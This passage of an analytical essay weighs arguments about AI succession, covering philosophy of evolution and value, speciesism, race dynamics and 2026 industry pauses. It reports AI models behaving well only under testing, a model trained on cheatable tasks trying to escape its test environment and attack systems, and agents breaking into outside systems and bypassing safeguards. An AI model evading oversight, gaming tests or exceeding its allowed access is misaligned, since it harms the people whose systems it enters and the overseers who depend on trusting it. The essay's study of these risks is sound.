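The quarrel reached the wider public on 25 November, when Axios reported on Anthropic staff who would hand some decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, relied on anonymous sources, and the company replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. She also cited an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide shows how somebody at the company once talked, but it is poor evidence of the company's current plans.

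Amodei's own remarks are better evidence. He told *The New York Times* in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In 2024 he predicted that AIs would lead research projects and give orders to humans. Neither remark is about government, but in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Those AIs would be doing a large part of what governments do, even if their standards came from human values.

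Amodei answered the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, nobody should sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He would also set limits on automating particular tasks. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision, and he thinks people will want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better.

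Sam Altman had said earlier in November, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as his. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. The accusation is plausible because a company can promise "agency" without giving up any sales. It also suits Anthropic to say that its competitors are no different.

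Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" and told Mills it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He added that some people who expect a handover don't think it is good. Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, denies that there is such a consensus. Neither is neutral, since Anthropic is the company under suspicion and Ball works for a competitor.

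### Control, welfare or both

Much of the quarrel comes from treating human control and human welfare as one thing.

| | Must people keep the final say? | Must the future go well for people? |
|---|---|---|
| Successionists, as Alexander describes them | No | No |
| Alexander | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Hendrycks | No, they would share power with AIs | Yes, weighted by connectedness |
| Laine | Yes, at least over their own lives | Yes |
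| Amodei | Yes, through democratic government | Yes |

Alexander and Amodei both want people to flourish, but they disagree about whether self-government matters apart from its results. Alexander judges a state by how well it serves people, so he could accept an AI government that served them better. Amodei would refuse one even if he knew it would make better decisions. Someone who shares Alexander's view of the state could still side with Amodei in practice, because they expect people who give up control to eventually lose their welfare too. In his proposals, Alexander assumes that engineers can prove this prediction about AI behavior wrong.

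Amodei's comparison with autocracy also doesn't cover every handover. An AI president that had won a fair election, and had to run again four years later, wouldn't be an autocrat. To rule it out, Amodei would have to argue that voters shouldn't be allowed to choose a machine, or that the machine would become too persuasive to lose an election. The comparison fits the AI army better, because if voters wanted to replace it, they would have no other soldiers to send against it.

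## Does winning a competition show what deserves to survive?

Scott Alexander and Dario Amodei disagree about AI rule, but both judge it by what it would mean for people. The selection argument judges it by who would win. In full, it runs like this:

1. In open competition, types that gain resources faster displace types that gain them more slowly.
2. AIs will gain resources faster than people.
3. So in open competition, AIs will displace people.
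4. Whatever wins an open competition is better than what it displaces.
5. The better type ought to have the resources.
6. So AIs ought to displace people.

The first three lines are a forecast, which the next section examines. The argument seems sound only if "better" changes meaning between lines 4 and 5. If it means "better at winning", line 4 is true by definition, but line 5 is unconvincing, because being better at stealing bicycles doesn't give someone a right to yours. If it means "worth more", line 5 is arguable, but line 4 needs evidence.

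### Hume, Huxley and Moore

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals start with claims about God or human affairs and then suddenly switch to claims about what people ought to do. He called this change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", in a passage quoted in First Things' *Ought and Is*. Scholars still argue about what he meant. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* discusses the usual reading, which is that you can't deduce an "ought" from an "is". For example, "the bath is overflowing" doesn't imply "you should turn off the tap" unless you add that floods are bad.

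Hume's point rules out going straight from line 3 to line 6, as Guillaume Verdon does when he tells effective accelerationists to follow the "will of the universe". It doesn't refute the full six-line argument above, because line 5 contains an "ought".

T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had defended Darwin in public for thirty years, attacked the idea that winning a competition shows what deserves to survive in an Oxford lecture in May 1893. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but noted that immoral ones had too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", he wrote in *Evolution and Ethics*. He blamed the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

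Huxley thought a society makes progress by replacing the struggle for existence with an "ethical process", which aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He therefore urged people to combat nature's process instead of imitating it. The critic Leslie Stephen answered him that August in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, fearing that humanity might "get the worst of it" in a fight with the cosmos. Stephen may have been right, but losing the fight wouldn't show that Huxley was wrong to urge it.

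Huxley had less to say about where the ethical standard comes from. He compared it to the sense of beauty, which would be just as strong if science explained how it evolved. The comparison won't persuade someone who finds the thought of a machine civilisation beautiful.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made the charge more precise in *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he held that goodness is a simple property, distinct from anything science studies, and he called denying this the "naturalistic fallacy". For example, "good" can't just mean "survived", because people can sensibly ask whether a type that has survived is good, and disagree about the answer.

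Moore accused Herbert Spencer of the naturalistic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Spencer says Moore was wrong, because Spencer distinguished the fittest from the best and even agreed with Huxley that human beings bring an "ethical check" to the struggle for existence. But Moore's accusation applied only if Spencer really thought his moral conclusions followed from evolution, and Moore noticed that Spencer elsewhere called conduct good because it was pleasant. If that was Spencer's view, he only had to show that more evolved conduct is generally more pleasant, which Moore thought would be extremely difficult.

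### Parasites and tumours

A young *Sacculina*, a kind of barnacle, swims freely and has limbs. When it finds a crab, it burrows in, loses its limbs and grows through the crab's body as a mass of threads. It sterilises the crab, which then tends the parasite's eggs as if they were its own. Selection made *Sacculina* simpler than its ancestors, and it thrives. Huxley wrote in 1890 that selection may work towards degradation, and gave the example of other parasites, those that live on the outside of animals. Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden* reproduces the remark.

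A tumour also wins by the definition of fitness, since its cells leave more copies than their neighbours. It usually dies with the patient, so a defender of selection could say that it loses in the end. But one tumour that arose in a dog thousands of years ago is still alive, and its cells spread from dog to dog during mating. Vets treat it with chemotherapy even though it has survived so long.

Defenders can reply that they want the most intelligent or productive type to win, and a tumour is neither. That's a sensible thing to want, but it makes intelligence or productivity the standard for what deserves to survive. Winning is then only a sign that something meets it, and not always a reliable one.

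### Is selection at least a good guide?

A more careful defender would say that selection began with microbes and produced creatures that think, feel and play, so it will probably go on producing valuable things if people leave it alone. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) calls this the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best.

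Bostrom first questions the record. Suppose life produces intelligent observers either on 99% of the planets where it starts or on only 0.1% of them. Anyone who asks which is true must live on a planet where it did. Our own success is what we would see in both cases, so it doesn't tell us which case we are in. (Some philosophers disagree, because they think that a person's existence is itself evidence for whichever theory predicts more observers.)

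He then grants that evolution reliably produces minds, and asks whether it would keep them. He imagines that people can copy their minds into computers and that engineers learn to separate a mind into modules. A copied mind can buy arithmetic from a specialist firm. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to run its personal life. A mind that insists on doing these things itself is like someone who knits their own cardigans, and more efficient rivals gradually outcompete it. Modules that fit a common standard work together best, so in the end there may be no complete minds left. Bostrom calls the result an "uninhabited society", in which the economy is richer and more intricate than ever but nobody is there to enjoy it.

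In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose everything that makes life worth living. Humour, dancing, friendship and sport helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they may not always do so. Perhaps the winners will be those who work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Both scenarios seem far-fetched partly because people today don't try very hard to reproduce. As Bostrom points out, a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Few men do, so present habits would eventually change under selection. The change would happen much faster among minds that can copy themselves in an instant.

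Play might survive as a form of display, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt it. Minds that reproduce by copying don't need to impress mates. An auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of judging it by its displays. And some displays are worthless in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl ceremonies of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

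Verdon claims in his *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that unconscious "zombie" machines would lose to conscious ones. If he is right, the first scenario couldn't last. The idea has some plausibility because consciousness probably does something useful for animals. But evolution had only living cells to work with, and engineers often solve the same problem differently. Airliners fly without flapping their wings, and chess programs have beaten every human player for about twenty years, though hardly anyone thinks they feel anything. Verdon doesn't explain what consciousness would do for a machine that it couldn't do more efficiently without it.

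Even if Verdon is right that the zombies won't win, his claim doesn't rule out Bostrom's miserable workers, who are conscious. It also suggests that he doesn't treat winning as the test of what deserves to survive. If he did, he would consider a victory for the zombies as good as any other and would have no reason to reassure people that it won't happen.

Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario. He argues only that nobody knows enough to trust competition, and he proposes changing what it rewards. For example, governments could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind that enjoy their lives. He denies that this would be "helping the weak and unfit", because laws and customs partly decide who is fit. A firm that works its staff seven days a week may beat its rivals in one country and be bankrupted by fines in another. This is a problem for anyone who wants the state to stand back and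 let the fittest win, since every set of property laws already favours some types over others.

He doesn't think private spending would be enough to protect the minds worth having. Stronger rivals might rob them, their values might drift, and people who wanted them to survive would each leave the cost to others. A single country that protected them would also fall behind countries that didn't. So he concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one ultimate decision-maker, could control evolution. That might be a democratic world government or just a very widely shared moral code. The danger is that a singleton with bad values would have no rival to correct it.

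### Does a more capable mind matter more?

Some successionists argue from the value of conscious experience rather than from selection. They say that experience is valuable wherever it occurs, so a world of digital minds with richer experiences than ours would be a better world. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, and that his uninhabited society would be a catastrophe because its machines feel nothing.

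This argument is utilitarian, and nothing in it comes from Darwin. The result of the competition matters only because of how the survivors feel. A utilitarian who thought blissful AIs were bound to lose to some dull but prolific machine would want to protect the AIs from competition, and one who thought the winners would suffer would want to stop them from winning.

The argument also doesn't favour minds just because they are capable, since a brilliant person can be miserable while a dog is happy. A successionist who infers value from capability must assume that more capable minds have better experiences or care about better things. Bostrom (2012) gives a reason to doubt this in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might devote itself to counting grains of sand.

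The answer then depends on whether AIs are conscious, and the leading theories disagree. According to global workspace theory, a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as memory, speech and planning. A computer could presumably do the same. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever software it runs. Asking the machine doesn't help much, because a language model has learned from billions of human descriptions of feelings and could describe a toothache convincingly whether or not it had ever felt anything.

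Uncertainty alone doesn't save humanity from utilitarian arithmetic. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 10, for a total of 100 billion. Suppose the same resources could run AIs with a total wellbeing of 10 trillion if they are conscious and zero if they aren't. If *p* is the probability that they are conscious, then replacing everyone raises the expected total whenever

*p* × 10 trillion > 100 billion

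which means whenever *p* is above 1%. Someone who cared only about expected totals would gamble the human race on a 2% chance that the machines feel something.

But the calculation assumes that conscious AIs would be happy. If they were as likely to be miserable as happy, and to the same degree, their expected wellbeing would be zero whatever the value of *p*. Nobody knows how to tell whether they would be happy or miserable. A patient utilitarian also has a good reason to wait. If a civilisation could last a billion years, a century of research on consciousness would use one ten-millionth of that time, while replacing people with machines that turned out to feel nothing could waste all of it.

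### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in the 1970s. *Science and Speciesism* explains that his objection to speciesism rests on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Larry Page reportedly used the word against Elon Musk, extending the charge to people who prefer humans to machines.

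The charge of speciesism also depends on consciousness, since a machine that experiences nothing has no interests in Singer's sense. Equal consideration protects people too. If a digital mind's interest in continuing to exist counts as much as a human's, then killing people to make room for machines is as wrong as the reverse. A person can therefore reject speciesism completely and still oppose replacement. To justify replacement, Page would have to add that the machines' interests are larger or more numerous, which repeats the utilitarian argument.

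The British philosopher Bernard Williams went further and denied that preferring humans is a prejudice. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argued that people don't have to think they matter to the universe in order to matter to one another. Bertrand Russell had written gloomily about how tiny the Earth is, but Williams preferred the attitude of Frank Ramsey, who said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends. Williams thought the universe has no point of view, so humanity can't pass or fail a test of cosmic importance. Richard Sutton, by contrast, asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe".

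Williams also compared the preference for humans with racism. Racists who had to defend themselves usually claimed, falsely, that their victims were less intelligent or less moral. People who prefer humans rarely offer a justification like this. When they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send help without asking how clever the occupants are. Anyone who tried to justify the preference by pointing to language and culture would have to explain why these count for more than the achievements of insects, which Williams considered one of evolution's most spectacular successes.

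Course notes titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* object that people would not make the same effort for a patient who had permanently lost consciousness. That seems doubtful, since firefighters carry comatose patients out of hospitals. A better objection in the notes is that Williams doesn't say which loyalties are acceptable. Most people approve of loyalty to a family and condemn loyalty to a race, so he needs a reason to treat loyalty to the species like loyalty to a family. Williams admitted that group loyalty often brings lies and violence.

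He did point to one difference, which is that animals can't join the argument, so the only question about them is how people should treat them. But a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how white people should treat them is already prejudiced. The difference doesn't help defend a preference for humans over AIs, because AIs can already argue back, whether or not they are conscious.

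Williams also attacked the idea of an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who takes in all the world's suffering impartially. He thought that anyone who felt all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet. Singer answered that the observer would take in the happiness too. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that no sane person could bear so much pain, whatever joy came with it. That is probably true of a person, but an imaginary judge needn't have human limits, so Singer has the stronger argument.

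### Whose side to take

Williams ended with a story that fits the AI debate better than his remarks on animals do. Benevolent aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies arrive and find that human cultures cause trouble. They offer to painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle and others resist. Williams then imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He asked, "Which side are you on?" and thought that people who had renounced all loyalty to their species would have no sure way to object.

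Singer, whom Grau quotes, answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could reach such a verdict, but said people should accept it if one did. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu answered similarly. He holds that what matters is being a person, with capacities such as reason and self-awareness, and that people might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. He added that humans could still resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this appeal to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether resistance could be morally right.

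Singer's answer is consistent but would be hard to act on. An AI that merely wanted the land and the power stations would also claim to be fair-minded and far-sighted, and people would have to judge its claim while knowing much less than it did. Even someone who shares Singer's principles should therefore resist until there is a way to check such claims.

Savulescu also argued that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes and who can breed with whom. He asked readers to imagine learning that half the people they know are made of silicon instead of carbon. Most readers wouldn't care, and he concluded from this that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that "human being" is an everyday idea, older than genetics, and that the silicon neighbours would count as human under it. If living a human life is what makes someone human, a data centre full of trading programs would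 not count. But a copied mind that still remembered its wedding and worried about its children might, which some opponents of AI may not like.

### What would change people's minds

If a well-tested theory of consciousness showed that digital computers can't feel, Daniel Faggella and Martin Rees would have no machine to step aside for, and the utilitarian case would fail. If it showed that AIs can feel, and how well their lives go, many utilitarians would have to take replacement seriously. Williams's resisters would then owe the machines decent treatment, but they wouldn't have to surrender. Neither finding would matter to someone who believes that winning is what counts, though few people seem to hold that view once they consider the dog tumour.

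The other disagreement is about whether anything can be valuable independently of those who value it. In Walker's interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer describes a long-standing division among philosophers. Immanuel Kant, Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit believed that some reasons apply to everyone, whatever they want. Hume and his followers denied this, as did Williams, who held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from what they already care about could lead them to do it. On his view, someone who loves humanity may have no reason to make way for a successor, but someone who cares only about the growth of intelligence may have no reason to spare humanity. Williams could oppose that second person but not prove them wrong.

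Even if Parfit's side is right that some reasons apply to everyone, successionists would gain less than they might expect, because, as Grau points out, one of those reasons could be a reason for human beings to care about humanity. Grau doubts that Parfit's side and its opponents will ever agree. Progress seems more likely on the question about consciousness, because researchers can at least run experiments on it.

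## Is replacement by AI inevitable?

The selection argument starts from a forecast that AIs will gain resources faster than people and displace them. Someone can believe this forecast and hate it, as Dan Hendrycks did three years before he proposed eigenism. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition will probably produce AIs that push people aside, unless companies and governments cooperate to weaken the competition.

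### How selection could act on AIs

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal rates of copying. Hendrycks expects many different AIs, because an army and a person who wants a secretary need different things. Inheritance doesn't require DNA or exact copying, so AIs can inherit traits when developers adapt an old model, reuse its training data or imitate a rival's product. Customers decide which designs spread. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, where Chrome beat Internet Explorer so thoroughly that Microsoft later built its own browser on Chrome's technology. AIs could also evolve much faster than animals, because a generation might last only minutes.

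Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. AIs that are harder to switch off will also last longer.

He doubts that the usual sources of kindness in nature would protect people. Animals return favours, but only while each has something to offer. They also help relatives, and he points out that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't, but a group made up only of AIs would eventually beat a mixed one.

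One objection is that people choose which AIs to copy, just as they bred wolves into dogs, and few customers want an assistant that steals from them. Hendrycks answers that people can only select for traits they can see. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests, and an AI might similarly behave well only when it is being tested.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, helps to show what is at stake here. It divides the change in any trait into two parts:

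change in the average = effect of unequal copying + effect of changes made during copying

Suppose half of all AI agents cheat, and each cheater leaves 1.2 copies for every copy an honest agent leaves. The cheaters' share then rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. If developers find and retrain one in twelve of the new cheaters, the share falls back to 50%. If they keep catching more than one in six, cheating dies out. Inspection can therefore eliminate cheating even when selection favors it. Hendrycks accepts that the question is how strong the selection pressure will be, but he expects clever cheaters to be hard to catch and hurried companies to skip the checks.

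Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other computer systems. The company's public models, trained with more screening, did not misbehave as much. But Anthropic admits that by spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that staff had wrongly dismissed some warnings. The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that rewards can spread a trait nobody wanted, though it examined training inside one company, not competition between companies.

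### A few galaxies a year

Hendrycks is alarmed that some technologists welcome succession, and thinks they confuse evolution with progress. He argues that unrestrained selection would be bad for the AIs too. It could trap them in endless arms races and, as in Bostrom's scenarios, eliminate any that valued anything besides their own spread. Someone who cares about humanity's successors therefore has a reason to restrain the competition that would shape them.

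Some people want to hurry AI development because the universe is expanding, and every year more galaxies move permanently out of reach. Hendrycks replies that slowing down would at worst mean losing "a few colonized galaxies per year." The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If delay loses four a year, waiting a century loses 400, or one in every 50 million. If haste raised the chance of losing them all by one in a million, the expected loss would be 20,000 galaxies, fifty times as many.

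This argument works against people who want to hurry for the sake of the cosmos, but not against those who, like Marc Andreessen, want AI to save lives now. About 60 million people die every year, and if AI could prevent many of those deaths, delaying it by a century would be terrible.

Hendrycks recommends more safety research, cooperation between countries and withholding rights from AIs for several decades. The last recommendation conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to grant AIs property rights, which they think would give AIs a reason to keep the peace. Hendrycks fears that rights would stop people from controlling which AIs spread.

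### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton makes a similar forecast without relying on natural selection. His first premise, that humanity has no unified government or point of view, is true. But people can agree on one rule without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, governments that disagreed about a great deal signed a treaty to phase down the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

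The second step is that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They probably will if they keep trying, since the brain shows that intelligence is physically possible. Sutton told Patel that today's language models lack real goals and don't learn from experience as animals do, so he thinks something important is still missing. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he once put the chance of roughly human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. But companies can build powerful AI without fully understanding it, so his conclusion could be true even if this step is false.

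The third step, that researchers won't stop at the human level, assumes both that they can go further and that they will choose to. The first assumption is plausible. Hendrycks notes that computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking every second. But that doesn't show that people would choose to build one.

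The fourth step is that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. This is a poor rule among people. Politicians decided when to drop the atomic bomb that physicists had designed, and people also get power through votes, inheritance and the loyalty of soldiers. The rule works better between species, and Hendrycks points out that the survival of gorillas now depends on us. Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and resources help with almost any goal. So this step is plausible for AIs that are much more intelligent than us and have long-term goals and the freedom to pursue them, but people may be able to decide whether AIs get those goals or that freedom.

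Most of the argument therefore depends on the first step. The second and third predict what researchers will do if nobody stops them, and the first is supposed to show that nobody can. In the speech BetaKit covered, Sutton criticised letters calling for a pause and limits on computing power. If succession is certain, these can't prevent it, so he could only object to the harm they do along the way.

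The phrase "over time" also makes inevitability seem easier to prove than it is, because an event that might happen in any given year is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose governments ban superintelligence, but every year there is a 2% chance that somebody builds it anyway. The chance that somebody has built it passes 50% after 35 years and reaches 87% after a century. But if enforcement improves so that the yearly risk falls by a tenth each year, the chance that anyone ever builds it is only about 18%.

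### A race that neither side wants

"No one can stop it" could mean that no single company or country can stop AI, or that all of them together can't. The first claim may well be true, but it doesn't imply the second. A city can reduce traffic by charging everyone to drive, even though no single driver can end a traffic jam by staying at home. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

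Here is an example with made-up payoffs for two sides, A's first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | −9, 3 |
| A races | 3, −9 | 0, 0 |

Each side does best if both hold back. Racing alone wins a lead but risks losing control of a hastily built system, so it is worth only 3. Holding back while the other side races is the worst result.

Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. Holding back is then A's better choice when

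4*q* − 9(1 − *q*) > 3*q*

which means when *q* is above 90%. If each side is only 60% sure of the other, both race and get nothing, even though both wanted to stop.

Now suppose inspectors visit each side. They never accuse an honest side, and they catch nine in ten secret racers. If they find nothing on either side, A's confidence that B is honest rises from 60% to about 94%, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.9375. B can make the same calculation about A, so both hold back. The inspections change what each side believes about the other, while their dispositions and the payoffs stay the same.

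Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder situation, like the one in Salib and Goldstein's model, in which each side does better by racing even when the other holds back. If racing alone were worth 6 instead of 3, inspection would not be enough, and each side would also need to expect a penalty of more than 2 for cheating. The penalty could be that the other side starts racing again, provided the inspectors discover the cheating in time. Which game the companies are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is, because someone who expects a disaster has less reason to want to win alone than someone who thinks AI is safe.

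Hendrycks gives a military example. A country at war believes that giving its AI weapons more freedom carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat if its enemy gives its own weapons that freedom. The country may sensibly take the risk, and so may its enemy. If both do, neither gains an advantage, and the chance that at least one loses control is 19% if the two risks are independent.

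### Bombs and germs

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Hendrycks credits international cooperation with stopping several countries from building the bomb. American and Soviet security guarantees to allies also helped. The countries that already had nuclear weapons showed much less restraint, and their stockpiles reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Treaties with on-site inspections and the end of the Cold War helped bring the total down to about 12,000.

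The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, but the United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty. Alibek was making A's mistake in the race example, and inspectors might have corrected it.

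Training the largest AI models, like making fuel for nuclear bombs, takes huge buildings full of specialised equipment that few companies can make. Satellites can find the buildings, but inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. AI is also harder to restrain than bombs because a thief can copy a finished model, which isn't possible with a warhead, and because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips. Companies also expect to earn enormous sums from AI, whereas nobody makes money by owning a hydrogen bomb. The nuclear case shows that rivals can restrain a dangerous technology for decades, but it gives little reason to think that restraining AI would be as easy.

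### Restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its next models safe enough. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research. This is the fear of getting −9 in the race example. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote let it relax its precautions if rivals did not take similar ones. They agree that the problem is real but conclude that a company facing it should campaign harder for regulation.

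The companies did pause some of their work later in the year, mostly after accidents. In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and certain larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. Its earlier post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reported "great cost and delays" from its new security work. Anthropic, whose models had also entered real computer systems without permission, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

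According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused again in September after a model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November, without an accident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days after training.

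These pauses refute the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, because companies gave up time and money while their rivals were still working. But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to stop and start. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rightly observes that "Neither company is fully pausing". Anthropic's smaller experiments continued during its November delay too, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Holding back for six weeks is also much easier than holding back for ten years while a competitor catches up.

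There is also evidence that governments can slow AI when they want to. Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls took two of Anthropic's models out of use for several weeks, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. But President Trump has resisted a general slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists his opposition among the obstacles, along with profit and competition with China. At the end of September, the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI.

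The companies say they want common rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September. Amodei now wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, and says only a law can make everyone comply. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that market leaders would use the rules to keep out competitors. His worry is reasonable, but a rule that slows the leaders would be an odd way to protect them.

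Companies that agree to slow down might also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article also describes a problem with checking compliance. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to track progress by how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this score differently, so the results are hard to compare and an inspector who relied on them could not tell which company had exceeded the limit.

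Outside auditors could eventually help AI companies verify that their rivals are slowing down. After a White House meeting on 3 December, companies that had signed Trump's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors are supposed to monitor the safety of models, which is different from checking whether companies are racing. So by early December, the leading companies had shown that they could slow down and said that they would like to, but they still had no agreed way to check on each other.

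### If it were inevitable

Even if Sutton is right that nothing can prevent succession, it doesn't follow that succession is good or that anyone should help it along. Everyone dies, but that doesn't excuse murder or make medicine pointless. People can't have a duty to prevent what they can't prevent, but they could still delay succession, influence what kind of AI takes over and protect those who live through it. Samuel Butler called for war on the machines even though he described their eventual supremacy as certain.

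A developer can't excuse building a dangerous system by saying that somebody else will build it anyway, just as a burglar can't excuse a theft by saying that the next passer-by would have committed it. If the developer is right, refusing would make less difference to the outcome. But it is often uncertain whether somebody else would build the same system as soon, because the next builder may be slower or more careful.

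The belief that nobody can stop AI can also be partly self-fulfilling. In the race example, each side holds back only if it is more than 90% sure the other will. Two governments that both wanted to stop could end up racing because each had heard the other would never stop.

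## Would open markets leave most people an income and political power?

AI could replace people without a race or a war if companies sold it to willing buyers, as a minimal state would allow, until nobody wanted to hire a person. Defenders of open markets often answer that people will always have something worth selling. This answer rests on the theory of comparative advantage, which is sound but implies less than many people who cite it think.

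### What comparative advantage guarantees

The English economist David Ricardo published the best-known example in 1817. He supposed that Portugal needed 80 workers to make a year's wine and 90 to make a year's cloth, while England needed 120 for the wine and 100 for the cloth. Portugal is better at both. But if Portugal makes all the wine and England makes all the cloth, 360 workers can produce what used to take 390, and both countries can share the gain.

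Salib and Goldstein apply the theory of comparative advantage to trade between AIs and people. If an AI's lead over a person is bigger in some tasks than in others, both can gain from some trade, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the person will earn enough to live on.

Suppose an AI translates 50 pages an hour and costs $10 an hour, so a page costs 20 cents. A person who translates five pages an hour can't charge more than that per page, and so can earn at most $1 an hour. In general:

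highest wage = cost of an hour of AI × (person's output per hour / AI's output per hour)

Any money the employer spends on a desk, insurance or correcting mistakes has to come out of the same dollar. If those costs exceed $1 an hour, the employer won't hire anyone.

Now suppose AI is scarce, and drug companies will pay $100 for the same hour of it. Anyone who uses that hour for translation gives up $100, or $2 a page, so the human translator can earn up to $10 even though the AI translates as well as before.

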